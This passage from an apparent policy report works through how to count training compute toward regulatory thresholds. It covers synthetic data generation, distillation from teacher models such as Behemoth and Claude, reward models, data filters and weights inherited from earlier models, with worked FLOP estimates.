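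The formula leaves out the text that the generator reads, which also takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Rephrasing a page into a text of the same length therefore takes twice the compute that the formula gives, unless the software processes the page once and writes several versions from it. If the generator reasons at length before each solution and the developer keeps only the solution, the count of generated tokens should still include the reasoning, which an acceptance rate based on whole samples would leave out.

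### How much developers generate

Arcee's Trinity Large, an open mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters, is one of the largest documented cases of synthetic data generation. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the project: about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing English web pages, 1 trillion in other languages and 800 billion of code. The full data mixture contained 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them.

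Pretraining Trinity took about 6 × 13e9 × 17e12 ≈ 1.3e24 FLOP. If DatologyAI used a generator with 3 billion parameters, rephrased texts at roughly their original length and kept all the output, generation took about 1e23 FLOP, or 8 per cent of pretraining. If it kept only one token in ten, generation took about 1e24 FLOP, or 75 per cent. Since a different company generated the data, this compute might not appear in the logs of the cluster that trained Trinity.

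Some developers use synthetic data that others have published. The training mixture in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes nine synthetic collections from Nvidia, which total 1.1 trillion distinct tokens. The developers repeated each collection two to six times, so the collections supply 3.8 trillion training tokens, about a sixth of the mixture.

Published data volumes don't always separate synthetic data from other data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists a release of 2.5 trillion new English tokens, but that total combines curated web pages with rephrased text and translations.

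PleIAs measured chip time as well as tokens. Its SYNTH dataset has about 80 billion tokens, generated from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Producing the final version took 6,145 H100-hours, while pretraining a 600-million-parameter model on it took 843. Generation used about seven times as much chip time as training, even though the model went through the data about twice.

PleIAs converts the 6,145 hours into 4.4e21 FLOP by assuming 20 per cent utilisation. The model that generated the questions had 12 billion parameters. If a model of that size had generated the whole dataset, the architecture method would give 2 × 12e9 × 80e9 ≈ 1.9e21 FLOP, less than half as much. Processing source passages and generating rejected samples could explain the gap, as could a true utilisation closer to 9 per cent.

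### The argument from reuse

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data because a developer can store the data and later train different models on it. They regard generating the data as closer to assembling a dataset than to training.

Developers reuse synthetic data across models. Nvidia released a set of synthetic legal texts alongside its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding them to the pretraining of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano raised its score on a legal test from 64.6 to 74.7. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* covers about 600 training runs, with models of up to 3 billion parameters and datasets of up to 200 billion tokens. Generating 200 billion tokens with the study's 7-billion-parameter generator takes 2.8e21 FLOP, 78 per cent of the compute needed to train the largest model on them once. Divided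 among hundreds of models, the compute used for generation is very small per model.

But reuse is a reason to divide the compute among several models, not to exclude it. All three rules count pretraining, even though a pretrained model can also be stored, reused and fine-tuned into many versions.

Leaving out generation can also make a recipe look more efficient than it is. PleIAs trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same architecture, one on SYNTH, one on Wikipedia text and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 42 per cent on multiple-choice tests. The other two scored 26 and 25 per cent, even after extra training in how to answer such questions. The SYNTH model also took the least time to train, at 843 GPU-hours against about 945 and 1,019. But four models in the paper share the SYNTH dataset, and adding a quarter of the time spent generating it raises this model's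 total to 2,379 GPU-hours.

This comparison is a good reason to report generation compute, but not to treat it as a measure of capability. The two weaker models were easy to outscore, because they scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on questions with four options. SYNTH also contains the kinds of questions, answers and reasoning that help on the tests. A dataset without them could have taken as much compute to generate and helped far less.

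Some synthetic data is both reusable and tied to one model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that produces "model-aware" data over three iterations. If the generator adapts to the current state of the model in training, generating the data would count as training compute under Erben and colleagues' own test. But the result is still ordinary text, which another developer could store and train on.

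### Can developers track it?

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including samples the developer rejects, but not the compute used in failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 therefore has to count the compute for all 100, but may not have to count any of it if the run was a failed experiment that produced no usable samples.

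Before the Commission finished the guidelines, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked it to drop this requirement. The submission argues that a synthetic dataset is unlikely to be included in full in the final training mixture, so the compute used to generate it has no direct connection to the data the model learns from. It also says that isolating the compute behind the portions that are used is "technically infeasible". The final guidelines kept the requirement.

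The first point is fair, but a developer can often correct for it. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in its mixture, and its developers sampled each phase of the mixture in proportion, so they could assign 85 per cent of the generation compute behind that mixture to the model. The Commission's text doesn't settle whether good data that the developer had no room for is "discarded" and so counts in full. Its 30 per cent error margin allows for an estimate under either reading.

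Some projects have tracked the compute behind their synthetic data, so calling this infeasible is too strong. PleIAs reviewed every cluster job related to SYNTH and found that 6,145 of the 16,044 hours went into the final dataset. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* likewise reports separate chip-hours for training its generator, running it and pretraining. Both are small research projects, whereas a large company may have pooled text from many teams and generators over several years without recording which model generated which text. It could start keeping such records now, but it may be unable to reconstruct the missing ones.

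Erben and colleagues argue against counting partly because rejection rates vary, but this is mainly a problem for outsiders who see only the finished dataset. The developer can work out the compute from the generator's size and its number of input and output tokens.

Compute is harder to estimate when the generator is another company's model, because owners rarely disclose their models' sizes. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed. Sometimes a rough upper limit is enough. PleIAs used 133 million tokens from Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro to train its own generators. Even if Gemini had a trillion active parameters, writing those tokens would have taken about 2.7e20 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the estimated compute for generating SYNTH.

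### One dataset before and after release

SYNTH's public release makes it possible to test the Commission's distinction. The Commission uses its cumulative count only to assess whether a model passes 1e25 FLOP, so a regulator would have no reason to apply it to a model this small, but the arithmetic is the same at any size.

At the speed PleIAs reports, pretraining the 600-million-parameter model took about 9e20 FLOP. While the dataset was private, the 4.4e21 FLOP used to generate it would also have counted, bringing the total to 5.3e21. Once the dataset is public, the total falls to 9e20, about a sixth as much, although the model's weights and abilities are the same.

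| What counts towards the model | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only (dataset public) | 843 |
| Pretraining and a quarter of generation | 2,379 |
| Pretraining and all of generation (dataset private) | 6,988 |
| Every job related to SYNTH, including other models | 16,044 |

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt developers who download SYNTH or collect machine-written pages from the web, but it doesn't apply to PleIAs, which knows how it made SYNTH.

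The exemption could also help a developer near the threshold. The developer in the worked example had a total of 1.02e25 FLOP at an acceptance rate of one in ten. If it published its 2 trillion synthetic tokens, the total would fall to 9e24. It could keep private the 18 trillion rejected tokens, which took nine tenths of the generation compute, since it didn't train the model on them. The guidelines don't specify whether the data has to be public when training starts, when the developer makes its estimate or when the model goes on sale.

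Rewarding publication has some merit, because competitors can then train on the same data and the developer's advantage shrinks. But access can come with conditions. According to *EngGPT2*, anyone who distributes a model trained on Nvidia's worked solutions has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. A narrower exemption would cover only public data that somebody else generated. Casper and colleagues propose counting whatever the same developer released shortly before a project, which would have a similar effect. Under their proposal, the developer in the example would stay above the threshold even if it published its data just before training.

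## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's compute?

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Counting only the compute the teacher uses to generate those outputs omits the compute used to train the teacher, which is usually far larger. Including it can raise the student's total twentyfold or more. Without it, a developer can report a small figure for a model that owes much of its ability to a very large training run.

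### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, if a sentence in the data ends "poured the tea into the cup", the correct last token is "cup" and every other token counts as equally wrong. A trained teacher instead gives each token a probability, perhaps 60 per cent for "cup", 25 per cent for "mug" and almost nothing for "carpet". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called these probabilities soft targets and argued that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers show how the teacher generalises, so a student can learn more from each example.

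Training reduces a number called the loss. Apart from a small term that keeps training stable, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the student's loss for each token as:

loss = (1 − λ) × L_text + λ × L_teacher

L_text = −log q(correct token)

L_teacher = −τ² × Σ p(a) × log q(a), summed over every token a in the vocabulary

- q(correct token) is the probability the student gives to the token that really comes next.
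- p(a) and q(a) in the sum are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a at temperature τ.
- τ, the temperature, divides both models' raw scores (logits) before the software turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out, so that unlikely tokens have more influence. The factor τ² offsets the weaker training signal that a higher temperature produces.
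- λ is the weight on the teacher. At 0 this is ordinary training, and at 1 the student only imitates the teacher.

For each token, training the student takes 6 FLOP per active parameter, and running the teacher to produce soft targets takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. If the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, running it takes more compute than training the student.

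Another form of distillation trains the student on text the teacher has written. This is a kind of synthetic data generation, and it works even if the developer cannot see the teacher's probabilities.

In codistillation, the developer trains the teacher and the student at the same time. The teacher already computes a probability for every possible next token during its own training, so reusing those probabilities as soft targets for the student takes almost no extra compute.

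### Distilled families

Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM as families in which distillation produced better models than ordinary pretraining, though they also cite a study that found the opposite. Few developers publish enough to calculate the training compute of both teacher and student. One early model for which both can be compared is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and used 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. Including BERT's training compute would make DistilBERT's total 34 times as large.

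The factor is even larger for Llama 3.2 1B, whose teachers had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3 models of those sizes took 7.2e23 and 6.3e24 FLOP. Together, that is about 100 times the 6.6e22 FLOP that the short formula gives for the student's pretraining.

Running these teachers may also have taken far more compute than training the student. If both had processed all 9 trillion tokens, the soft targets would have taken:

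2 × (8e9 + 70e9) × 9e12 ≈ 1.4e24 FLOP

That is more than double the 6.5e23 FLOP the European Commission derived from chip-hours for a model that appears to be Llama 3.2 1B. If it is that model, either Meta used the teachers on only part of the data, or the published chip-hours exclude the compute used to run them.

### Behemoth and Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a much larger case. Meta codistilled Llama 4 Maverick (17 billion active parameters) from Llama 4 Behemoth (288 billion) during pretraining, changing the weight on the soft targets as training went on. Behemoth produced the soft targets for most of Maverick's data during its own training, and Meta ran it separately only on data added for Maverick. Meta has not disclosed further details of the distillation, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

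Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens:

6 × 17e9 × 22e12 ≈ 2.2e24 FLOP

The forum post *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* also puts the model's training compute at about 2e24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 5.2e25 FLOP for Behemoth. That estimate is preliminary because Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Maverick.

An analyst can ignore Behemoth's training, add all of it to Maverick's total, or divide it among Behemoth's students and other uses.

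| What counts towards Maverick | FLOP | Multiple of its own training |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 2.2e24 | 1 |
| Its own training and a tenth of Behemoth's | 7.4e24 | 3.3 |
| Its own training and half of Behemoth's | 2.8e25 | 13 |
| Its own training and all of Behemoth's | 5.4e25 | 24 |

Adding all of Behemoth's training overcounts for at least one reason. The estimate of 5.2e25 includes any training Behemoth had left when Maverick was finished, and that training cannot have helped Maverick.

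Dividing the teacher's compute among its uses avoids counting the same operations several times, but someone has to decide how many uses there are. Maverick's total is 1.09e25 FLOP with six equal shares, which is above the EU's threshold of 1e25, but falls to 9.7e24 with seven. A developer could therefore lower the totals of existing models, without changing those models, by distilling one more student from the same teacher.

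Equal shares also assign a brief experiment as much of the teacher's compute as a flagship product. Dividing the compute in proportion to the tokens the teacher processes for each purpose would fix that. But if the teacher also answers millions of users, nearly all of its training compute would be assigned to that use, and the student's share would be close to zero however much it learned.

### Does a frozen teacher depend on its student?

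Erben and colleagues leave out the teacher's training but count the compute used to run the teacher. For Maverick this would matter a great deal. Had Meta used a finished Behemoth to produce soft targets for all 22 trillion tokens, running it would have taken:

2 × 288e9 × 22e12 ≈ 1.3e25 FLOP

Maverick's total would then be 1.5e25, almost seven times its own training and above the EU's threshold.

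Their reason for including this compute does not fit their own test, which asks whether a computation's results depend on the current state of the model in training. They say the results do in distillation with soft targets. But a frozen teacher run on a fixed text gives the same probabilities whatever the student's current state, so by this test its computation should not count. The developer could store the probabilities and later use them to train a different student with the same vocabulary.

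The test gives a clear yes when the student writes text and the teacher then scores it, as in the last stage of DeepSeek-V4's post-training. The text changes as the student improves, so the teacher's probabilities for it also change.

One could defend the classification on practical grounds, because Erben and colleagues also include processes that are inseparable from the training loop. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the soft targets for each token of text take up 400 kilobytes. For 22 trillion tokens they would fill nearly 9 million terabytes, so a developer has good reason to compute them during training and then discard them. But it could instead store only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position, which would take far less space. Whether the computation counts would then depend on whether the developer stores the targets or computes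 them during training.

The classification also treats similar uses of a teacher differently. If Behemoth had written 22 trillion tokens of reusable text for Maverick, generating them would have taken the same 1.3e25 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would exclude all of that compute. They acknowledge in the annex to their study that distillation raises its own accounting questions and needs special consideration. A consistent rule would be better, either counting the compute used to run the teacher in both cases or counting it only when the teacher's output depends on the student.

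### Thirteen million exchanges with Claude

Commercial AI services usually give customers text rather than probabilities, so distilling through one means training on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

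Anthropic relied mainly on request metadata and network addresses, which outsiders cannot check, and it competes with all three companies. Its account of MiniMax is fairly specific, though. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release.

The compute behind these exchanges has to be guessed, because Anthropic publishes neither their length nor Claude's size. MiniMax was mostly after coding and tool use, which involve long inputs. Assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, counting both what Claude read and what it wrote, and 100 billion active parameters:

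2 × 100e9 × 13e6 × 10,000 = 2.6e22 FLOP

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, took 5.0e25 FLOP. The exchanges would have taken about 0.05 per cent of that. If they were ten times as long and the model ten times as large, they would have taken 2.6e24 FLOP, still under 2 per cent of the 1.5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training the larger Claude Opus 4. MiniMax probably used later models, and if those took more compute to train, the percentages would be lower.

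Some of the exchanges may never have become training text. Anthropic says that such campaigns also produce reinforcement learning tasks and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers.

The choice of accounting rule matters a great deal because training Claude took far more compute than running it for these exchanges. Counting only the exchanges would add 2.6e22 FLOP to MiniMax's model, which is negligible for a large model. Counting the teacher's training would add 5.0e25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold. Under the second rule, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would add as much as MiniMax's 13 million if both companies used the same Claude model. MiniMax also used at least two Claude models, and it has no way of knowing how much compute went into training either.

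Dividing Claude's training compute by usage would give MiniMax a tiny share, since Claude has many other customers. That share would be a poor measure of how much the exchanges helped MiniMax, because a few million well-chosen answers on one subject might help a competitor far more than the same number of ordinary conversations.

### Capability without the compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue that a distilled student can gain capabilities that would normally take much more compute. They say such methods aim to raise a model's "adjusted compute", the compute needed to reach the same performance by training from scratch. A developer could therefore train an "incognito" teacher above a compute threshold, never release it, and sell a student that stays below the threshold.

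They estimate that distillation and related methods reduce compute by up to tenfold, but the evidence is mixed. Some of it compares the sizes of student and teacher models, which does not show whether they perform equally well or how much data each needed. Some comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning, one of which matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In the only direct comparison of language models they chart, distilled models reached the same performance with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

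The difference matters for one of their proposals, which would lower the threshold for a distilled model in proportion to the compute saved. A tenfold saving would lower the EU's threshold to 1e24 FLOP, putting Maverick above it, while a 2.5-fold saving would lower it only to 4e24 FLOP, leaving Maverick below.

Teacher compute is a poor measure of what the student gains. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that the student's prediction error depends on its own size, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's prediction error. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through that error. If two teachers reach the same error but one uses half the compute, they should produce equally good students, but counting the teachers' training compute would give the students different totals.

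They also found that beyond a certain point a better teacher can produce a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Extra teacher compute would then raise the student's total compute while lowering its ability. Their models were small and trained only on English web text, so the exact numbers may not apply to a model like Behemoth.

An older experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows that compute and improvement can be only loosely related. They trained ten speech recognition models of the same design and distilled their averaged predictions into one model of the same size. Its accuracy was 60.8 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for a model trained normally, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. If the distillation run took as much compute as training one of the ten, counting the teachers' compute would make the distilled model's total eleven times as large.

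### Counting the teacher once

The main argument against adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total is that the teacher's total already includes it. Llama 4 Scout, the third model in the family, also learned from Behemoth. If Behemoth's 5.2e25 FLOP counted towards all three models, the family's combined total would exceed the compute actually used by about 1e26 FLOP. A total for a company or the whole industry should therefore count the teacher's training only once.

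This argument holds only if somebody counts the teacher. Epoch AI could list Behemoth because Meta had announced it, but a secret teacher appears in no public list. Counting the teacher once also doesn't explain, to a reader who sees only the student's figure, why the student is so good for its compute.

Busbridge and colleagues found that when a teacher has to be trained for a single student, using the whole compute budget to train the student normally gives a better result. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that secretly trains a teacher only to keep a student's declared compute below a threshold would therefore waste compute, but might accept the waste to avoid the legal duties.

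For a single model, the most useful report would give the compute used to train the student and the compute used to run the teacher, then name the teacher and state its training compute separately. A developer that keeps these figures secret can still say whether training involved a larger model. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

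A regulator could also take the teacher's compute into account without adding it to the student's. As an alternative to lowering the threshold, Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a student whose teacher is above the threshold should have the same legal duties as a model above it. Maverick would have these duties because its teacher, Behemoth, is above the threshold, whether or not Meta ever released Behemoth. Nobody would have to decide what share of Behemoth's training compute to count toward Maverick.

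This proposal's weakness is that it has no lower limit. It could affect many more developers than Pistillo and Villalobos expect. They reason that fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 1e25 FLOP when they wrote, but many more can train on the output of such models. They mention Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six built using GPT-4's answers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, so Orca's developers would have the same duties as GPT-4's.

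## Do reward models, filters and other auxiliary models count?

In addition to teachers, developers use auxiliary models in training to score answers, predict rewards and sort web pages. Most of these models never reach users. Their compute ranges from almost nothing to more than that of the training stage they support.

### What they do and where the cost lies

| Model | Job | Training it | Running it |
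|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model or grader | Scores answers during reinforcement learning | Usually fine-tuning of an existing language model | At least once per rollout |
| Value function | Predicts how much reward an unfinished rollout will earn | Continues throughout reinforcement learning | On every rollout token |
| Data classifier | Rates documents so that the developer can discard poor ones | Often a few chip-hours | Once per document |
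| Image or audio encoder | Converts pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process | Its own pretraining | On every input, in training and in the product |

A reward model is trained to score outputs using examples of human or machine judgments, while a grader can be a plain program or any language model given instructions. The training software uses a value function to identify which steps of a rollout went better than expected. Some methods, such as GRPO, don't use a value function.

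An encoder is a special case because it becomes part of the released model.

### Preference training for Tülu 3 405B

Erben and colleagues test their rule on the preference optimisation of Tülu 3 405B, which takes six steps:

1. Collect prompts.
2. Have a pool of outside models, and the model itself, answer them.
3. Have a strong model, such as GPT-4o, score the answers.
4. Pair better answers with worse ones and drop the rest.
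5. Run a frozen copy of the model over the pairs and record the probability it gives each answer.
6. Train the model on the pairs, using the recorded probabilities for comparison.

They treat the prompts, answers, scores and pairs as reusable data and exclude the compute used to produce them. The probabilities from step 5 are useful only for a model that starts from the same frozen copy, so step 5 counts along with the training itself. The two steps process 150 million tokens and make up the 5e20 FLOP of Tülu's preference optimisation, a quarter of it in step 5. The base model took about 4e25 FLOP.

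The excluded steps could easily have taken more compute. If a grader with 200 billion active parameters processed ten tokens for every one the developer kept, scoring would take 2 × 200e9 × 1.5e9 = 6e20 FLOP. That is still under 0.002 per cent of the base model's compute, so whether these steps count makes no practical difference for this recipe.

It would matter in a larger run, and one part of it is doubtful because the model wrote some of the answers in step 2 itself. Those answers depend on the model's state, just as rollouts do, and Erben and colleagues count rollouts. Another developer could train on the stored answers, but they could also train on stored rollouts.

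### What filtering the web costs

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes one of the best-documented filtering pipelines. The company Essential AI used a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents, about 24 trillion tokens, by subject, type and quality. The job ran on 512 AMD MI300X chips for about a week, or 90,000 chip-hours. If the classifier read every document in full, that took:

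2 × 0.5e9 × 24e12 = 2.4e22 FLOP

At their peak of about 1.3e15 FLOP/s, the chips could have done at most 4.2e23 FLOP in that time, about 4 per cent of the EU's threshold of 1e25.

Other projects report using very different amounts of compute per document. *Gaperon* (2025), which covers a family of English and French models, describes using a small classifier, while *propella-1* (2026) describes running a model with 4 billion parameters that records 18 properties of each document.

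| Pipeline | Documents | Chip-hours | Chip-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaperon*, English web text | 6.5 billion | 2,800 | 0.4 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 23.6 billion | 90,000 | 3.8 |
| *propella-1*, one deployment | 500 million | 13,800 | 28 |

The chips and document lengths differ, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Training the classifier takes far less compute than running it. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of medical web text, reports 4 to 7 GPU-hours of training for each property to be rated. Some of the training labels came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Developers commonly have a large model label a sample, then train a small model on those labels to process everything else.

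The reason is clear from the ratio of filtering compute to training compute. If F is the classifier's parameter count, N the new model's active parameters and s the share of tokens that survive, and the model trains once on each surviving token, then:

filtering ÷ training ≈ F ÷ (3 × N × s)

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on the best tenth of the data. A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters adds 1.7 per cent to the training compute. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the one that supplied Essential AI's labels, would add 107 per cent if it read all the data itself.

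Developers can also start with checks that take little compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports that deduplication and simple rules cut the non-multilingual web text from 111 trillion tokens to 19.5 trillion. Quality classifiers then removed half of the remainder.

Erben and colleagues exclude this work as data preprocessing. The European Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models but does not mention running them as filters. Its general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Running a quality filter contributes to them, so it probably counts. Casper and colleagues count data curation. They exempt work that only reduces societal risk, but that exemption would not cover a classifier that rates quality and harmfulness in the same pass.

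Transcription is harder to classify. Reflection used a vision-language model to turn PDFs into text for Beam's training data. The model generates every token, as it would for synthetic data, but the content comes from the PDFs. The Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data but doesn't say whether transcripts are synthetic. Its general rule again suggests that the compute used for transcription should count.

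### When a grader becomes expensive

A grader that reads a rollout once takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Generating the token and training on it takes 8 FLOP per active parameter of the model being trained. If R is the grader's active parameter count, then:

grading ÷ (generating + training) ≈ R ÷ (4 × N)

A grader as large as the model adds 25 per cent to the compute used for reinforcement learning, and one ten times as large adds 250 per cent. A grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a score uses more.

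Whether that matters for the total depends on how much reinforcement learning there is. If reinforcement learning takes about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, as it probably did for DeepSeek-R1, a grader has to be six times the model's size to use up Erben and colleagues' 20 per cent allowance by itself. If the two stages take equal compute, a grader twice the model's size is enough.

Such graders are plausible. GPT-4o, the grader in the Tülu case, is probably much larger than many models developers have trained with its scores, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

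Reinforcement learning has also become large enough for the compute used in grading to matter. Reflection ran it on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or some 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. The run generated over 100 million rollouts. Judge models ran separately from the model being trained and graded only selected tasks. On software tasks, tests first determined whether a submission worked, and a judge then checked the passing ones for cheating. Checking only the submitted code takes much less compute than reading a whole rollout, which also includes the model's reasoning and tool outputs.

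Beam also shows that whether a judge's compute counts can depend on how the judge is used. When a judge scores a submission, the result depends on what the model can currently do, so Erben and colleagues would count the computation. Reflection also had judges vet tasks before training. In one review, it called a judge three independent times for each of three criteria and rejected a task if any valid answer was negative. The vetted tasks can be reused, so this computation would not count. But Reflection also chose tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the particular model, and Erben and colleagues do count compute used to select data based on the model's current performance. A developer that checks quality and difficulty in one pass would have to split the compute between the two.

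### Models trained against each other

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves by training against the current version of the other. The developer usually releases only the first network, but Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train and run both, because neither could have reached its final state without the other. For a frozen reward model, they count only the compute used to run it.

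They don't discuss value functions, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A value function learns from the model's latest rollouts and makes predictions that the model learns from. A value function as large as the model adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token for prediction and 6 for its own training, which doubles the usual total from 8 to 16.

The Commission, by contrast, exempts the training of value functions and reward models by name, so it would count 10, the original 8 plus 2 for the predictions. If a developer uses as much compute on the model's own reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the total would be a third higher under Erben and colleagues' reasoning than under the Commission's guidelines.

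The exemption makes sense for a reward model that a company trains once and uses for several products. It is harder to defend for a value function, which serves one training run and appears in that run's logs. If the developer keeps retraining a reward model on the main model's answers as that model improves, the two models depend on each other, and the reward model's training would also count under Erben and colleagues' reasoning.

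The Commission adds that the exemption applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". This is confusing when one network is both models, as in AlphaGo Zero, which used shared weights to predict moves and the likely winner. Training the network to predict the winner then updates the model itself, and the Commission says elsewhere in the guidelines that any compute directly contributing to updates to the model should count. That rule should take precedence, because otherwise a developer could exempt part of ordinary training by giving the model an extra output.

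### Encoders inside the released model

All three rules count the training of an encoder that the developer builds and releases as part of the model. Erben and colleagues add up the compute of separately trained parts even if the developer joins them only just before release. The Frontier Model Forum's narrower rule rarely gives a different result, because developers usually train the combined model further, or at least the layers that connect the parts.

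Auxiliary models tend to take little compute to train. Training an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters on 10 billion images, each converted into 256 tokens, takes about 9e21 FLOP, or 0.1 per cent of a pretraining run of 9e24 FLOP.

Developers often freeze one part of a model while training another. Erben and colleagues' figure of 4 FLOP per frozen parameter is correct for a frozen language model that takes input from an encoder being trained, because the error signal has to pass back through the language model to reach the encoder. A frozen encoder at the input needs only 2 FLOP per parameter, since nothing before it is being trained.

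### Why the compute does not measure the help

Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell how much an auxiliary model's compute improves the model it serves, even with full access to the developer's records. They add that even if the gain in capability were measured, there would be no reliable way to convert it into FLOP.

Reflection's tests of its web classifier come close to such a conversion. The company trained a series of small models on baseline data and fitted a curve that relates the loss L to training compute C:

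L = a × C^b + c

Here a, b and c are fitted constants, and b is negative because more compute lowers the loss. The curve gives the compute the baseline would have needed to match the loss of a model trained on differently filtered data. Dividing that by the compute the model actually used gives the "compute efficiency" of the change. Reflection's classifier had a compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to the classifier behind DCLM, an open dataset, so the baseline would have needed 35 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

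The figure is an average over small models on general web text, and English web pages make up only 35 per cent of Beam's training tokens. If it nevertheless held for the whole model, whose pretraining took 6 × 23.4e9 × 23.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP, the better classifier would have saved about 1.2e24 FLOP. Running a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters on the 15 trillion English tokens left after the simple rules would have taken about 1.5e22 FLOP, an eightieth as much. Neither number is a good entry for the classifier's contribution to the model, because the smaller one understates how much the classifier helped and the larger one is computation that nobody performed.

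More compute doesn't reliably produce a better filter either. FineMath, an open collection of mathematical web pages, used a 118-million-parameter classifier to process 7.1 billion documents. Essential AI's classifier was about four times as large and processed more than three times as many. Yet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a test model solved 26.4 per cent after further training on FineMath and 21.3 per cent after further training on Essential AI's main mathematics selection. FineMath had the advantage of software that extracts mathematical text properly, and Essential AI's labels were also used for other subjects, for which they worked well.

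The quality of a classifier's labels can matter more than the number of operations it takes. Reflection used its own labels to train a classifier of the same simple type as DCLM's. Reflection's classifier scored 0.85 at predicting a stronger model's judgments of ordinary web pages, and DCLM's scored 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of this gap arises because Reflection's labels came from such judgments, but its classifier also did better than DCLM's when Reflection trained models on the data each classifier selected.

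Auxiliary compute is best reported as a count of operations, without weighting it by usefulness. For a frozen grader or filter, a developer needs to state only the active parameters and the number of tokens processed, and anyone can then calculate the compute used to run it. If another company owns the model and keeps its size secret, the developer can still report the tokens and give a range for the active parameters.

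| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model once | No | No | Yes |
| Scoring rollouts with it | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Training a value function alongside the model | Probably yes | No | Yes |
| Training a data-quality classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Running it over the data | No | Probably yes | Yes |
| Training an encoder for the released model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

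## How is compute counted when a model starts from an earlier model's weights?

A teacher or grader influences a new model only through the text, probabilities or scores it supplies. A new model can also start from an earlier model's weights, which contain everything the earlier model learned. Lineage compute is the compute spent on such earlier models, and it is often much larger than the compute the new release adds.

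DeepSeek-R1, for example, started from the weights of DeepSeek-V3. Its reinforcement learning took about 6e23 FLOP and V3's pretraining took about 3.3e24, so R1's total is about 6e23 or 3.9e24, depending on whether V3's pretraining is counted. The difference is much larger for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which builds on the open weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia used about 1e23 FLOP on reinforcement learning, while Meta had used 3.8e25 on pretraining. The total is above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP only if it includes Meta's pretraining.

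### Ways to reuse weights

In continued pretraining, the developer loads a finished model's weights and keeps training it to predict text, usually on new data. The extra compute is 6 × active parameters × new tokens. A developer can also apply new post-training to an old base model, as DeepSeek did for R1. Neither method changes the shape of the network.

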